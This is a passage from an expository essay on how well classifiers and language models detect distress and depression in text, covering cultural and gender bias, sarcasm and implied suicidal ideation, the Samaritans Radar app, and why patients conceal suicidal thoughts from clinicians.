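They then trained models to predict PHQ-9 scores from the posts of one group and tested them on people whose posts the models had not seen. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual scores for the models based on words and themes:

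| Training posts | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| By White participants | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| By Black participants | 0.204 | 0.126 |

Models built on BERT's numerical representations of the posts showed the same pattern at slightly lower levels. Models trained on similar amounts of Black participants' posts did no better for Black participants, although the usual remedy for such a gap is to add training data from the group a model performs worse on.

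In a published reply, *Large language models for depression prediction*, Wang (2024) argues that the second row casts doubt on the results, because a model should do best on the kind of data it learned from. But each test group had about 434 people, so the difference between 0.204 and 0.126 could easily be chance. The difference between 0.392 and 0.132 is much too large to be chance. Wang's stronger objection is that the researchers used BERT only to turn posts into numbers, when they could have adapted the whole network to the task, so their results don't show the best that a model can do.

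Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in the language of Black individuals, or may show in features they did not measure, such as tone of voice. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argues that the setting is a more likely explanation. Facebook posts are public, and people who already face prejudice have good reason to keep signs of mental illness for private conversations, so distress missing from their posts may still appear in text messages or therapy. De Freitas also expects newer models, which were trained on far more text by Black writers, to do better.

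These explanations lead to different predictions. If Black participants hold back in public, their private messages should track depression better than their posts do. If they express distress in other terms, a model that has learned those terms should detect depression even in their public posts. Rai and colleagues' data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and one may hold for some people and not others. De Freitas points out that Black Americans vary widely in education, income and cultural identity.

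### From one language to another

Grammar can also affect the count of "I". *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression*, a study of Korean speakers, reports no reliable link between "I" and the severity of depression, and one proposed reason is that Korean speakers often leave pronouns out. But Chinese speakers often do too, and *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that students with depressive symptoms used "I" more when recalling negative memories, so grammar can't be the whole explanation. The Korean participants all had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, so the study may have missed a difference between patients and healthy people.

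The editorial *Depression across cultures and linguistic identities* reports that Romanian patients with major depression used "we" forms more often than "I" forms. In Rai and colleagues' American sample, "we" was more common among people with less depression. A detector that learned from the American sample to treat "we" as a healthy sign might underestimate depression in such patients.

Even a marker that works in several languages may need a different cutoff in each. *Detecting depression in speech using verbal behavior analysis* compared English, Italian and Russian speakers with and without depression. People with depression used fewer words of seven letters or more, averaging 17.7 on this measure compared with 19.4 for people without depression. But Russian speakers averaged 24.7 and English speakers 11.6, a gap about eight times as large. A detector that used one cutoff for all three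 languages would mostly sort people by language.

A multilingual language model can learn such differences from examples, and developers can use collections like *BRIGHTER* to test whether it has. But a model could match the readers' labels in every language and still miss distress that writers leave out of the text because of local norms.

### Veterans and fathers

Norms also differ between communities that share a language. Aquilina and colleagues asked the raters in their study of Reddit posts whether each poster was seeking support. In a random sample of 40 posts from each community, outsiders thought 86.3 percent of the veterans' posts sought support, while fellow veterans thought 62.7 percent did. The researchers link this difference to norms of self-reliance among veterans. A veteran who describes a bad week may only want to tell people about it, and fellow veterans seem to allow for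 that.

On the fathers' forum, insiders' odds of perceiving distress were about seven times as high as outsiders', although with so few posts the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22. In the full collection, which included extra emotionally worded posts, insiders and outsiders each perceived distress in about 77 percent of posts. Shared norms therefore seem to matter most for understated posts, which collections of obviously emotional examples tend to leave out.

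### Posts by men and by women

The largest test of a difference between groups, *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026), concerns gender. It used posts from TalkLife, a social media platform where people share how they feel and tag each post with a mood. The researchers kept 16 tags, such as Lonely, Anxious, Furious and Happy, and grouped them into five emotions and then into positive and negative. After excluding very short and very long posts, they had 1,711,514 posts in English from 146,883 people who gave their gender as male or female.

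Earlier research gave reasons to expect a bias in either direction. Women are often underrepresented in training data, which could make models less accurate for them. But women also tend to express emotion more openly, and men report more difficulty describing their feelings, which could make models less accurate for men. Smirnov and colleagues therefore registered both hypotheses before running the analysis.

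The researchers tested dictionaries, including LIWC and VADER; trained classifiers, mostly built on networks similar to BERT; and nine language models small enough to run on the team's own computers, which kept the posts private. They converted every output to positive, negative or neutral and counted two kinds of error. A *valence error* reverses the writer's tag, for example by scoring a post tagged Sad as positive. A *salience error* gives a neutral score to a post with an emotional tag. If a classifier scored a third of the sad posts as negative, a third as neutral and a third as positive, both error rates would be 50 percent under the researchers' definitions, although it would be wrong about two thirds of the posts.

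For the dictionaries and trained classifiers, the valence errors were:

| Level of comparison | Comparisons | Error significantly higher for men | Error significantly higher for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Five emotions | 45 | 43 | 0 |
| Sixteen mood tags | 144 | 115 | 0 |

With 1.7 million posts, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so the counts show how consistent the bias is, not how large it is. All nine language models also made more errors of both kinds on men's posts. Smirnov and colleagues treat this part as exploratory because they had not preregistered it, and they did not test larger commercial models.

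The bias might come from the people who label training data. To check, the researchers used 1,001 short descriptions of events that had made their writers feel a given emotion, such as fear or guilt. Five annotators read each description with the emotion word removed and chose an emotion from a list of seven. Of their labels, 27.8 percent were wrong for men's descriptions and 23.6 percent for women's. When the researchers took the majority vote for each description, the error rates were 23.4 and 18.2 percent, and the difference between these two rates was barely statistically significant.

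The annotators did not know the writers' gender, so they cannot have applied a stereotype about men directly. Either the men's descriptions contained fewer clues, or the annotators were less familiar with the clues that men gave. LEIA, a classifier trained on posts that the writers themselves had labelled, still made more valence errors on men's posts, which suggests that better labels would not remove the whole problem. But if women wrote most of its training posts, LEIA may have learned women's ways of writing best.

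### How a difference in errors looks like a difference in feeling

Smirnov and colleagues also worked out how this bias could mislead a researcher who compares two groups. Suppose that the same share *f* of men's and women's posts express sadness. A classifier misses a share *e* of the women's sad posts and a larger share, *e* + Δ, of the men's. It therefore detects sadness in *f*(1 − *e*) of the women's posts and *f*(1 − *e* − Δ) of the men's. The *bias attribution factor* is the percentage by which the women's figure exceeds the men's:

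(1 − *e*) / (1 − (*e* + Δ)) − 1

The share *f* cancels out, so the factor is the same whether sadness is rare or common. With *e* = 0.30 and Δ = 0.10, the factor is 0.70 / 0.60 − 1, or about 17 percent. If 300 of 1,000 posts by each group are sad, the classifier finds 210 of the women's and 180 of the men's. The researcher would report that women post about sadness 17 percent more often, although both groups post about it equally often.

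A crisis service would care more about the posts the classifier missed, 90 by women and 120 by men. It missed a third more posts by men than by women, about twice the gap the factor implies.

Across the models and mood tags, the factor was above 10 percent in 48 percent of cases, and it reached about 50 percent in the worst. The averages for some negative moods were:

| Mood tag | Average bias attribution factor |
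|---|---|
| Furious | 16.6% |
| Lonely | 15.5% |
| Anxious | 12.4% |
| Sad | 8.6% |
| Stressed | 8.5% |
| Angry | 5.3% |
| Annoyed | 3.8% |

The low figures for Angry and Annoyed fit the common idea that norms permit men to show anger more than sadness, but the figure for Furious does not.

For comparison, Smirnov and colleagues mention a 20 percent rise in anxiety on social media after the election of a Spanish prime minister, and a 40 percent rise in sadness in the United States after the basketball player Kobe Bryant died. The bias usually affects such studies less than this comparison suggests, because the factor compares a group made up only of women with one made up only of men. If the share of men among a platform's active users fell from 60 to 40 percent, the classifier in the worked example would detect sadness in 66 percent of sad posts instead of 64, an apparent rise of about 3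 percent. The bias matters much more when comparing a mothers' forum with a fathers' forum.

The study judges classifiers against public mood tags, which reflect what users choose to show and may differ from what they feel. A lonely man may write an irritable post and tag it Annoyed because other users will see the tag. A classifier that scores the post as negative then counts as correct, although the data don't record his loneliness. If men do this more than women, the true gender gap in detecting felt distress is larger than the one Smirnov and colleagues measured. The study also misses men who would never join a platform for sharing feelings, and the people who do join have already set aside some of the norms against sharing them.

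### Whether to score people by group

Adjusting distress scores for these group differences can misjudge people who don't fit their group's pattern. If a service raised men's scores because men tend to be reticent, a man who talks freely about his feelings would get an inflated score. Giving more weight to headaches when the writer is Chinese carries the same risk. Dere and colleagues' results suggest that a group label may reveal little about one patient, since knowing whether someone came from the Changsha clinic or the Toronto one would barely help predict whether she would mention depressed mood.

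Group labels can also cause practical harm. When Aquilina and colleagues told models that posts came from the men's forum, the share of posts that the models rated as more distressed than insiders did fell from 27 to 24 percent, but the share rated as less distressed rose from 12 to 18 percent. The models made more errors overall, including more of the kind that leaves a distressed person unnoticed.

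A detector that ignores group membership already favours one group's style. Smirnov and colleagues' classifiers had no information about who wrote each post, and they still misread men more often. Rai and colleagues' models trained on White participants' posts would have served White patients about three times as well, measured by correlation, without using race as an input. Dere and colleagues note that researchers could just as well ask why Western patients emphasize psychological symptoms. A detector trained mostly on English text would treat that emphasis as the normal form of distress.

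Ignoring group membership does not make a detector neutral, but that doesn't justify adjusting individual scores by group. A developer can use group membership to test a detector without using it to score anyone. If the test shows that the detector misses 40 percent of distressed men and 30 percent of distressed women, the developer can look for the expressions it misses and train the detector on them, which helps anyone who uses those expressions, including women. Because some people don't express their distress in text at all, the service can also ask every user directly. Comparing each person's messages with their own earlier ones would adjust for someone whose family calls every late train "awful", but it would not help detect distress in someone who has always played down their feelings.

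Testing a detector by group requires a criterion that means the same thing in each group, and questionnaire scores may not. *Measurement invariance of the center for epidemiological studies depression scale*, which compares elderly Chinese and Dutch people, warns that standard measures validated mainly in the West may record some symptoms too often or too rarely in Eastern countries. In China, a 1993 survey found mood disorders in fewer than one person in 1,000, while a 2006–2007 survey in Shenzhen put lifetime depression at 6.5 percent, according to *The Effectiveness of Somatization in Communicating Distress*. The surveys covered different places and used different methods, and such a large difference probably has more to do with what people were asked and were willing to tell an interviewer than with how they felt. A detector tested against the 1993 answers would have seemed to raise far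 too many alarms.

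## Irony, dark humour and indirect speech

Two sisters raised with the same norms can get very different scores from a detector if one of them jokes about everything. Suppose a colleague asks Ruth how work is going, and she answers "Living the dream." Her words are positive, but she means that work is bad. Knowing what she means still doesn't establish how she feels. Ruth dreads going in, but another employee who gives the same answer every morning may just enjoy grumbling.

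A detector can therefore err by taking the words literally and scoring Ruth as happy, or by recognizing the irony and scoring the contented grumbler as miserable. Most research on irony concerns the first error, because researchers usually study what writers meant rather than what they felt.

### Five kinds of indirect message

*Irony* is speech whose intended meaning differs from its literal meaning, and *sarcasm* is irony that expresses criticism or contempt. Hyperbole exaggerates, and understatement plays things down. Dark humour makes a joke of something painful, often to help the speaker bear it. Other writers only imply their distress, by mentioning facts from which a reader could infer it. The table gives an invented example of each, with the result to expect from a word counter or a classifier that sees one message at a time.

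| Kind | Message | What the writer feels | Likely reading | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | "Great, a third night shift. Just what I needed." | Exhausted, close to tears | Positive | Distress too low |
| Hyperbole | "This exam is killing me" | Bored and slightly nervous | Strongly negative, perhaps a crisis alert | Distress too high |
| Dark humour | "If the chemo doesn't get me, the hospital food will." | Frightened, and a little better for joking | Negative, or "only a joke" | Either direction |
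| Understatement | "Things have been a bit difficult since the funeral." | Overwhelmed by grief | Mildly negative | Distress too low |
| Implication | "I've found the cat a good home and paid all the bills." | Suicidal | Neutral or positive | Distress far too low |

No single correction fixes all five. A service that lowers its alarm threshold to flag the cat's owner will also flag more students with exams.

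Some messages are hard to interpret even on careful reading. One tweet in a research collection reads, "The control button just fell off my laptop. How symbolic for my life." The writer called it sarcastic. It could come from someone amused by a broken laptop, or from someone who feels that her life is out of control and is saying so indirectly.

### What writers meant and what readers saw

Early sarcasm detectors learned from hashtags such as #sarcasm or from annotators' judgments, but these two sources can disagree badly. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, examined an older collection in which annotators had judged tweets with the hashtags removed. Of the 831 tweets that had carried a sarcasm tag, the annotators judged 58 percent not to be sarcastic. Hashtags can also mislead, since someone can write "#sarcasm annoys me!" sincerely.

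In *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019), the pair had already separated *intended sarcasm*, which the author means, from *perceived sarcasm*, which a reader sees. To collect intended sarcasm, they asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own. Users also had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rephrase it plainly. The tweets had to be at least 48 hours old, so that nobody could write one for the survey, and the researchers discarded responses that took less than three minutes. A linguist then checked the sarcastic tweets and sorted them by type. The final collection had 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets, none with the usual sarcasm hashtags.

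Only 12 of the 777 examples were understatements. People asked for an example of their sarcasm probably don't think of phrases like "a bit difficult", so such a collection contains little training data on one of the most common ways people hide distress.

Three outside annotators also judged the test tweets. The researchers chose annotators of the same gender and from the same country to reduce disagreement, but pairwise kappa was still only 0.36 to 0.39. The annotators' majority vote recognized 61 of the 87 tweets that the writers had meant sarcastically, but it also marked 50 sincere tweets as sarcastic, for an F1 score of 0.616.

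Software did much worse. Oprea and Magdy rebuilt the neural networks with the best published results on older collections, confirmed that their versions performed as well as the originals, and tested the same designs on iSarcasm:

| Network | Source of the older labels | F1 on the older collection | F1 on iSarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense-LSTM | Annotators | 0.666 | 0.318 |
| SIARN | Hashtags, then annotators | 0.741 | 0.342 |
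| MIARN | Hashtags | 0.874 | 0.364 |
| 3CNN | Reddit users' own sarcasm tag | 0.788 | 0.286 |

A program that marked every tweet as sarcastic would have scored about 0.3. Only about one tweet in six in iSarcasm is sarcastic, which explains part of the fall because F1 tends to drop when the target is rare. But the Reddit comments in the last row had a similar share of sarcasm, so rarity is probably not the whole explanation. That collection was also more than 20 times larger than iSarcasm.

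The writers' explanations are more useful than the labels for detecting distress. One tweet thanks an author for being "so entertaining" at a book signing. The writer explained that the author had accused her of lying about her travel plans, and in her plain version she says she is angry at being embarrassed in front of a crowd. Another tweet recommends staring into the fridge without choosing anything as a "cool way to diet", and its writer was only making fun of indecision. Both tweets count as intended irony, so even a perfect sarcasm detector would not show that only the first conceals anger and humiliation.

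### Language models on sarcasm that writers labelled themselves

Other researchers soon took up the method. According to *CS-UM6P at SemEval-2022 Task 6* (2022), a competition that year included English and Arabic tweets labelled by their authors.

Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, collected sarcasm labels from both writers and readers. They asked 188 people to imagine being a friend or colleague of a man called Steve in a series of situations, such as receiving a watering can from him when they own no plants. Participants typed a reply to every situation before learning that they would rate their replies for sarcasm, so the rating question could not prompt them to be sarcastic. Other people then rated the same 7,040 replies. Writers labelled 31 percent of the replies sarcastic and readers labelled 34 percent, but BERT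 and two similar models predicted readers' labels better than writers' labels. Readers can judge only from the text and the situation, so this is what one would expect if writers sometimes rely on something that is in neither.

The same paper cites a fall in F-score from 0.75 to 0.33 when models trained on readers' labels had to predict authors' labels. Yi, Xia and Long (2025), in *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning*, found a similar gap with newer networks. Three models trained on part of an author-labelled collection scored between 0.69 and 0.78 on the rest. Models trained on that collection and tested on one of five reader-labelled collections, or the reverse, scored between 0.30 and 0.65. The collections also came from different websites and contained different kinds of irony, so the labels are only one possible cause of the gap.

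In *SarcasmBench*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested eleven large language models on six sarcasm datasets and found that smaller models trained specifically for sarcasm did better. Gole and Miranskyy (2025), in *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance*, used political comments from Reddit whose writers had tagged their own sarcasm. A version of GPT-4 with no special training reached an accuracy of 0.70 and an F1 score of 0.75. After training on such comments, Meta's Llama-2-13b reached 0.83 on both measures, about as good as the average person.

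GPT-4's accuracy and F1 scores imply that it labelled about half of the sincere comments sarcastic. Half of all the comments were sarcastic, and a model that recognizes 90 of 100 sarcastic comments but also labels 50 of 100 sincere ones sarcastic has an accuracy of (90 + 50) / 200 = 0.70 and an F1 of 180 / (180 + 50 + 10) = 0.75. A service that reversed a message's sentiment whenever this model detected sarcasm would misread many sincerely positive messages as negative. Most of its reversals would be mistakes, because only 8 to 12 percent of ordinary remarks are sarcastic, by the estimates that Jang and Frassinelli cite.

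*Sarc7* (2025) breaks down errors by type of sarcasm. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o most often mistook deadpan, polite and self-deprecating sarcasm for sincerity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also made this mistake with deadpan remarks, but it usually took self-deprecating remarks for deadpan ones, so it still recognized them as sarcastic. People often mention their own troubles in a deadpan or self-deprecating way, so these errors matter more for measuring distress than missing an insult would.

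These models are all at least a generation old, and a current model would probably be better at recognizing what writers mean. However, none of these collections records what the writers felt.

### Distress that a message only implies

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, built a test for the most dangerous case in the table of examples. Their collection, DeepSuiMind, contains 1,308 messages that suggest suicidal thoughts without stating them. The researchers started from thinking patterns that psychologists associate with suicide risk, such as a mental link between oneself and death, or treating one failure as total failure. They added a difficulty, such as a factory closure, and had a language model write a message that replaced any mention of death with indirect images, such as staring at a blank screen. They kept a message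 only if two annotators agreed that it contained suicidal thoughts.

Eight models then replied to the messages, and GPT-4 graded the replies. An appropriate reply had to avoid making the person feel worse, offer more than general reassurance, avoid encouraging dependence on AI, and suggest professional or social support. The researchers counted a reply as harmful if it scored below 60 out of 100. They ran the test twice, the second time with a warning that the user had been "expressing existential concerns about purpose, belonging, and meaning". Four of the eight models show the pattern:

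| Model | Appropriate replies | Appropriate, with warning | Harmful replies | Harmful, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.7% | 87.9% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.8% | 34.3% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.5% | 62.8% | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.8% | 35.0% | 20.3% | 10.5% |

The larger Llama 3.1 model had the lowest rate of appropriate replies without a warning, at 35.8 percent. All the models did better on messages that included a concrete difficulty, such as debt or bullying, than on messages that didn't.

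The researchers conclude that explicit warnings help. The warning reduced harmful replies in seven of the eight models, but also appropriate ones in six. Perhaps the talk of purpose and meaning led models to respond philosophically instead of suggesting a helpline.

These figures measure replies, and a model can notice a risk and still reply badly. The collection also has no non-suicidal messages, so a model that urged everyone to seek help could get a perfect score without detecting anything. Li, Yang and their co-authors discarded any message in which the annotators did not both see suicidal thoughts, which removes the cases that readers miss. Because a language model wrote the messages, nobody felt the distress in them. The test is best read as a measure of how models respond to distress that attentive readers can perceive, and most of these models did poorly on it.

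### Samaritans Radar

In October 2014 Samaritans, a British charity that runs a helpline for people in distress, launched Radar, a free web app that scanned the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed for key phrases. BBC News' *Samaritans app monitors Twitter feeds for suicide warnings* lists "tired of being alone", "hate myself" and "help me" among them. When a tweet matched, Radar emailed the subscriber a link to it and advice on offering support.

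Researchers at Cardiff University had found some of the phrases on websites where people express suicidal thoughts. A PsyPost article by one of them says that the team removed some false alarms by refining the list after a test with 300 young people. This method finds phrases that suicidal people use, but other people may use the same phrases far more often. The magazine The Psychologist gives the example of "I want to kill myself", which people who are not distressed at all often say as hyperbole. Engadget's *Why Samaritans' app to spot depressed tweets does more harm than good* (2014) pointed out that a sad song lyric or a line from a film could also set off an alert. According to SiliconANGLE's *Suicide watch for your Twitter friends with Samaritan Radar* (2014), Samaritans admitted at launch that the app was "not good at sarcasm or jokes".

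The blogger celesteh signed up to see what alerts the app would send. The first was for a tweet complaining that the response to a spate of railway suicides had been a big Samaritans billboard instead of more money for mental health care. The second arrived about 20 minutes after a tweet whose writer threatened suicide "right now", with an exclamation mark. Any current language model should recognize the first tweet as a political complaint. The second could be a joke or an emergency, and a friend who knew the writer would be better able to tell which than any program that had only that sentence.

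Digiday, citing The Register, reports that users confirmed only 4 percent of the flagged tweets as genuine. The page behind each alert asked "Are you worried about this Tweet?", so the figure probably reflects followers' judgments rather than the writers' feelings.

The app ended mainly because of objections to its monitoring, rather than because it misread jokes. Radar had about 3,000 subscribers but monitored more than 1.6 million accounts, whose owners had neither consented nor been notified. Critics warned that a bully or stalker could subscribe and learn when someone was at their lowest. Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* (2016) adds that the designers had treated any negative tweet as a cry for help, when many people with mental health problems were using Twitter to express how they felt. Some of them said they would have to censor themselves, which would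 have made the app's data worse.

Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, nine days after its launch, apologized a week later, and closed it permanently in March 2015. The charity had justified the app partly with a 2013 study that linked the rate of tweets by people at risk to suicide rates. Such a link, like the match between *Der Standard*'s forum and its readers' mood, provides little information about any one writer.

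### Whether more context solves the problem

The optimistic view is that Radar failed because it matched phrases, and that a larger model with a longer memory will understand people as a good friend does. Much of the evidence supports this. Gole and Miranskyy found that trained models got better at detecting sarcasm with every increase in size. Some tweets in iSarcasm can be understood with only background knowledge or the rest of the conversation. One writer jokes that a friend's winnings of 5,000 pounds "will do him for a while". The friend had cashed out a bet early and missed 295,000, which a model may well be able to tell from the earlier messages.

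The book signing tweet is different because it contains only thanks. Unless the writer mentioned the quarrel elsewhere, a model of any size has no evidence of it. Sometimes the missing information is in the voice or face. For *ProSarc* (2026), two people listened to 50 television clips that a sarcasm detector had been least sure about, and their judgments agreed with a kappa of only 0.34. In at least six clips, neither heard any sarcasm. A third person watched the video and marked a sarcastic moment in every clip, though being asked to mark where the sarcasm began and ended may have encouraged this. Jang and Frassinelli report that the annotators of an older collection of television scenes had a kappa of 0.23 for most scenes, even though they had both the video and the preceding dialogue.

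A person's earlier messages are the most promising kind of context, since they could show that Ruth says "Living the dream" only after bad nights. But they can also lead a model to miss real distress. If a man has joked about wanting to die every Monday for three years, that history would justify ignoring the joke, even on a Monday when he means it.

More context can help a detector only when the missing fact is recorded somewhere. A researcher could estimate how often that happens from collections like iSarcasm, by reading the writers' explanations and counting how many rely on something that appears in neither the tweet nor the surrounding conversation. Until there is such a count for messages about distress, higher scores on sarcasm tests are weak evidence that detectors will stop missing people like Ruth.

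Unlike Radar, a chatbot can ask Ruth what she meant. If it asks, "Is that a joke, or has it been that bad?", she can tell it, if she is willing to drop the joke.

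## People who hide, soften or stage their distress

*Strategic self-presentation* means choosing what to show of oneself to influence what a particular audience thinks or does. Ruth might drop the joke for her sister and keep it up for her manager. People follow display norms mostly out of habit, but they adapt strategic self-presentation to who is reading and what that reader might do next, so one feeling can produce very different messages within an hour.

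### Four messages on one bad day

Suppose Ruth is miserable and, on the same day, tells her team's group chat "All good here!" to look competent. She tells her mother, who is recovering from an operation, that work is busy but fun, because she doesn't want to worry her. On a form from her employer's health scheme, she ticks "not at all" for every symptom because she fears that her manager will see it. Then she writes to her doctor to ask for two weeks off and says she hasn't slept at all, because she doubts that three weeks of bad sleep will be enough.

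Ruth wants to protect her image, spare someone else, avoid a consequence and get help. The first three motives usually make a detector's score too low, and the fourth makes it too high. Averaging the four scores would not show how she felt, because the mix of audiences depends on who happened to need an answer that day.

Roske, Ragnini and colleagues (2026), in *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, note that people may also perform or exaggerate symptoms in online communities where having a disorder brings attention and belonging. In those communities, people protect their image by showing more distress rather than less.

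Good figures on overstated distress are hard to find. *Inconsistencies in Self-Reports of Suicidal Ideation and Attempts Across Assessment Methods* (Deming, Harris and colleagues, 2021) mentions anecdotal evidence that some volunteers report suicidal thoughts they have never had in order to qualify for a paid study. The clinical extreme is factitious disorder, in which people feign or produce illness in themselves. *A descriptive, retrospective case series of patients with factitious disorder* mentions a view that some of them pretend to be physically ill to hide psychological difficulties, since physical illness is more socially acceptable. The paper also suggests that doctors under-diagnose the psychiatric form because it is harder to identify.

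A service that treated high scores with suspicion would probably make things worse, because fear of seeming to want attention is one reason people hide distress.

People may present themselves on social media as happier than they are. Positive emotions outnumbered negative ones in the posts that Li and colleagues collected, but the writers may have been happy, or may have chosen cheerful posts to submit. A better test compares posts with private mood reports from the same days. In the Facebook study by Kross and colleagues, counts of emotion words did not match such reports. Posts that exaggerate happiness could explain that result, but so could the crudeness of counting words.

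### What clients keep from their therapists

People sometimes lie even in therapy, where they go to talk about how they feel. The psychologists Barry Farber, Matthew Blanchard and Melanie Love asked 547 American therapy clients whether they had ever lied to their therapist about any of 58 topics. According to Refinery29's *We're Lying & Keeping Secrets From Our Therapists*, 93 percent said they had.

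That figure is weak evidence about distress, because someone with only a 5 percent chance of lying on each of 58 topics would have a 95 percent chance of lying at least once. The answers on particular topics are more informative. Fifty-four percent had lied about how bad they felt, 39 percent about how severe their symptoms were and 31 percent about suicidal thoughts. The article's writer recalls telling a therapist "fine" after waking up too depressed to get out of bed.

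Software like Faust and colleagues' would score such a session as better than it was. A questionnaire might not reveal the error, because the client can give the same account on it. In one TikTok video that Roske and colleagues describe, a person filling in a symptom questionnaire moves a pencil between "not at all" and "very often" before answering each item, then chooses "not at all" every time.

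To learn why people hide suicidal thoughts in particular, Blanchard (2017), in *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy*, put an open question to 107 clients who had done so. Three trained coders sorted their answers into categories, and a client could fall into several:

| Reason for concealing suicidal thoughts | Share of 107 clients |
|---|---|
| Any practical consequence | 73% |
| Involuntary admission to hospital | 52% |
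| Unwanted medication or a change of medication | 11% |
| Other people finding out | 8% |
| Harming or upsetting loved ones | 7% |
| Effects on career or schooling | 4% |
| Avoiding shame or another painful emotion | 28% |

*Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* covers two large American samples and four threats: depression, suicidality, abuse and sexual assault. Among people who had experienced depression, 38.1 percent of one sample and 29.0 percent of the other had not told their clinician. Among people who withheld at least one of the four threats, embarrassment was the most common reason, given by more than 70 percent in each sample.

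The two studies asked in different ways, but the difference in motives also makes sense. Patients who report low mood mainly risk embarrassment, because a clinician can do little against their will, whereas those who report suicidal thoughts may be hospitalized involuntarily. Blanchard's sample included few men and an unknown mix of mild and severe cases, so the 52 percent may not hold for patients in general.

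Roske and colleagues studied TikTok videos instead of interviewing people. They took the 25 most-viewed videos for each of four searches, such as "lying to my therapist", and coded the 98 that remained after exclusions. Of the 90 that gave a reason for hiding symptoms, 34.4 percent presented honesty as leading to punishment, usually a hospital stay, and 31.1 percent concerned other people's feelings and impressions. Five creators feared upsetting the therapist. Two said they didn't know what they felt, which is Martin's difficulty and not a strategy.

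Popular videos are also performances, so these percentages describe what people post about concealment, not how common each motive is among patients. The videos, which together had more than 73 million views, do show people saying publicly what they would not tell a clinician.

People may also hide more of their distress as they get worse. Patients interviewed for *Deterioration in mental health* described hiding distress from others as part of their decline. Suppose a woman's felt distress rises over three months from 4 to 6 to 8 on a 10-point scale, while the share she expresses falls from three quarters to a half to a quarter. Her expressed distress is then 3, 3 and 2. A clinic tracking those scores would see a slight improvement in the month she felt worst.

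### Denial of suicidal thoughts

Joseph Obegi, a clinical psychologist, reviewed 22 studies of people who denied having suicidal thoughts. *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (Psychiatric News, 2021) reports his finding that about half of the people who had such thoughts denied them when a health professional or researcher asked. About half of the people who died by suicide had denied having suicidal thoughts in the week or month before their death.

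Berman (2018) examined the records of 157 patients who died by suicide and found that two-thirds had denied suicidal thoughts the last time a practitioner asked. Half of those patients died within two days of that answer.

The largest analysis, *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019), pooled 71 studies that recorded whether people had expressed suicidal thoughts and whether they later died by suicide. Only 41 percent of those who died had expressed such thoughts at the earlier assessment, and only 22 percent had in non-psychiatric settings. A text detector that recognized every suicidal thought stated in those assessments would therefore have missed more than half of the people who died.

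Some of these people answered honestly. In the 29 studies that followed groups of people over time, the average follow-up was about nine years, long enough for suicidal thoughts to begin after a truthful "no". Deming and colleagues add that an episode of suicidal thinking most often lasts between a few minutes and an hour, so even a denial two days before a death may have been true when given.

Deming and colleagues asked 72 adults from the Boston area, and then 169 veterans, about suicidal thoughts and attempts over their whole lives. They asked about whole lives to separate changed answers from changed thoughts. Each person answered in a phone interview, in person and on paper, then filled in an exit survey and sealed it in an envelope. The researchers had promised never to link the exit survey answers to a name, and no staff would open the envelopes until data collection was finished.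 An honest answer on the exit survey could not lead to an intervention or cost anyone the payment.

The researchers chose veterans for the comparison group because they had said on the phone that they had no suicidal thoughts, so any inconsistency in their answers could only raise the share reporting them. The increase from zero on the phone to 23.7 percent in the envelope therefore looks more dramatic than it is.

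The veterans' reports of past suicide attempts are better evidence, since answers could change in both directions. Of the 123 who denied an attempt in person, 11 reported one on the exit survey in the envelope. Of the 37 who reported one in person, only one denied it on the survey. The comparison is still flawed because the interviewer asked about attempts with "at least some intent to die" and the survey left those words out.

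Deming and colleagues could not establish why some people answered inconsistently about suicidal thoughts. None of these people admitted to answering inaccurately on purpose. Some may have interpreted the question differently each time, and others may not have wanted to admit a lie even anonymously.

Some people seem to disclose more to a good listener than on an anonymous form. Blanchard cites a study of 355 clients at a college counselling centre, 13.8 percent of whom denied suicidal thoughts on the intake form and then acknowledged them to a counsellor. Students surveyed by Hom, Stanley and colleagues for *Are you having thoughts of suicide?* said they had answered most accurately when the person asking worked in mental health. But in one study in Obegi's review, nearly 60 percent of the people who had reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them in a phone interview less than 24 hours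 later.

### Talking to a computer

In 2014 a team led by Gale Lucas at the University of Southern California tested whether people would be more open with a machine. The team recruited 239 adults for an interview modelled on a clinic's intake appointment (Hatmaker, *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor*). An animated figure on a screen, which the team called a virtual human, asked about their health. The team told half of the participants that the figure was fully automated and that nobody was watching, and told the rest that a person in another room was controlling it.

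According to HealthExec's *Patients share more with virtual docs*, people who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosure and less effort to manage the impression they made. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

Within each group, software ran the figure for some participants and a person ran it for others, which separated the effect of what people believed from the effect of who was actually in control. The team's *It's only a computer* reports that who was actually in control affected only how usable people found the system. The greater openness came from believing there was no human operator. In Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, the researchers attribute this openness to "the sense that no one is observing or judging".

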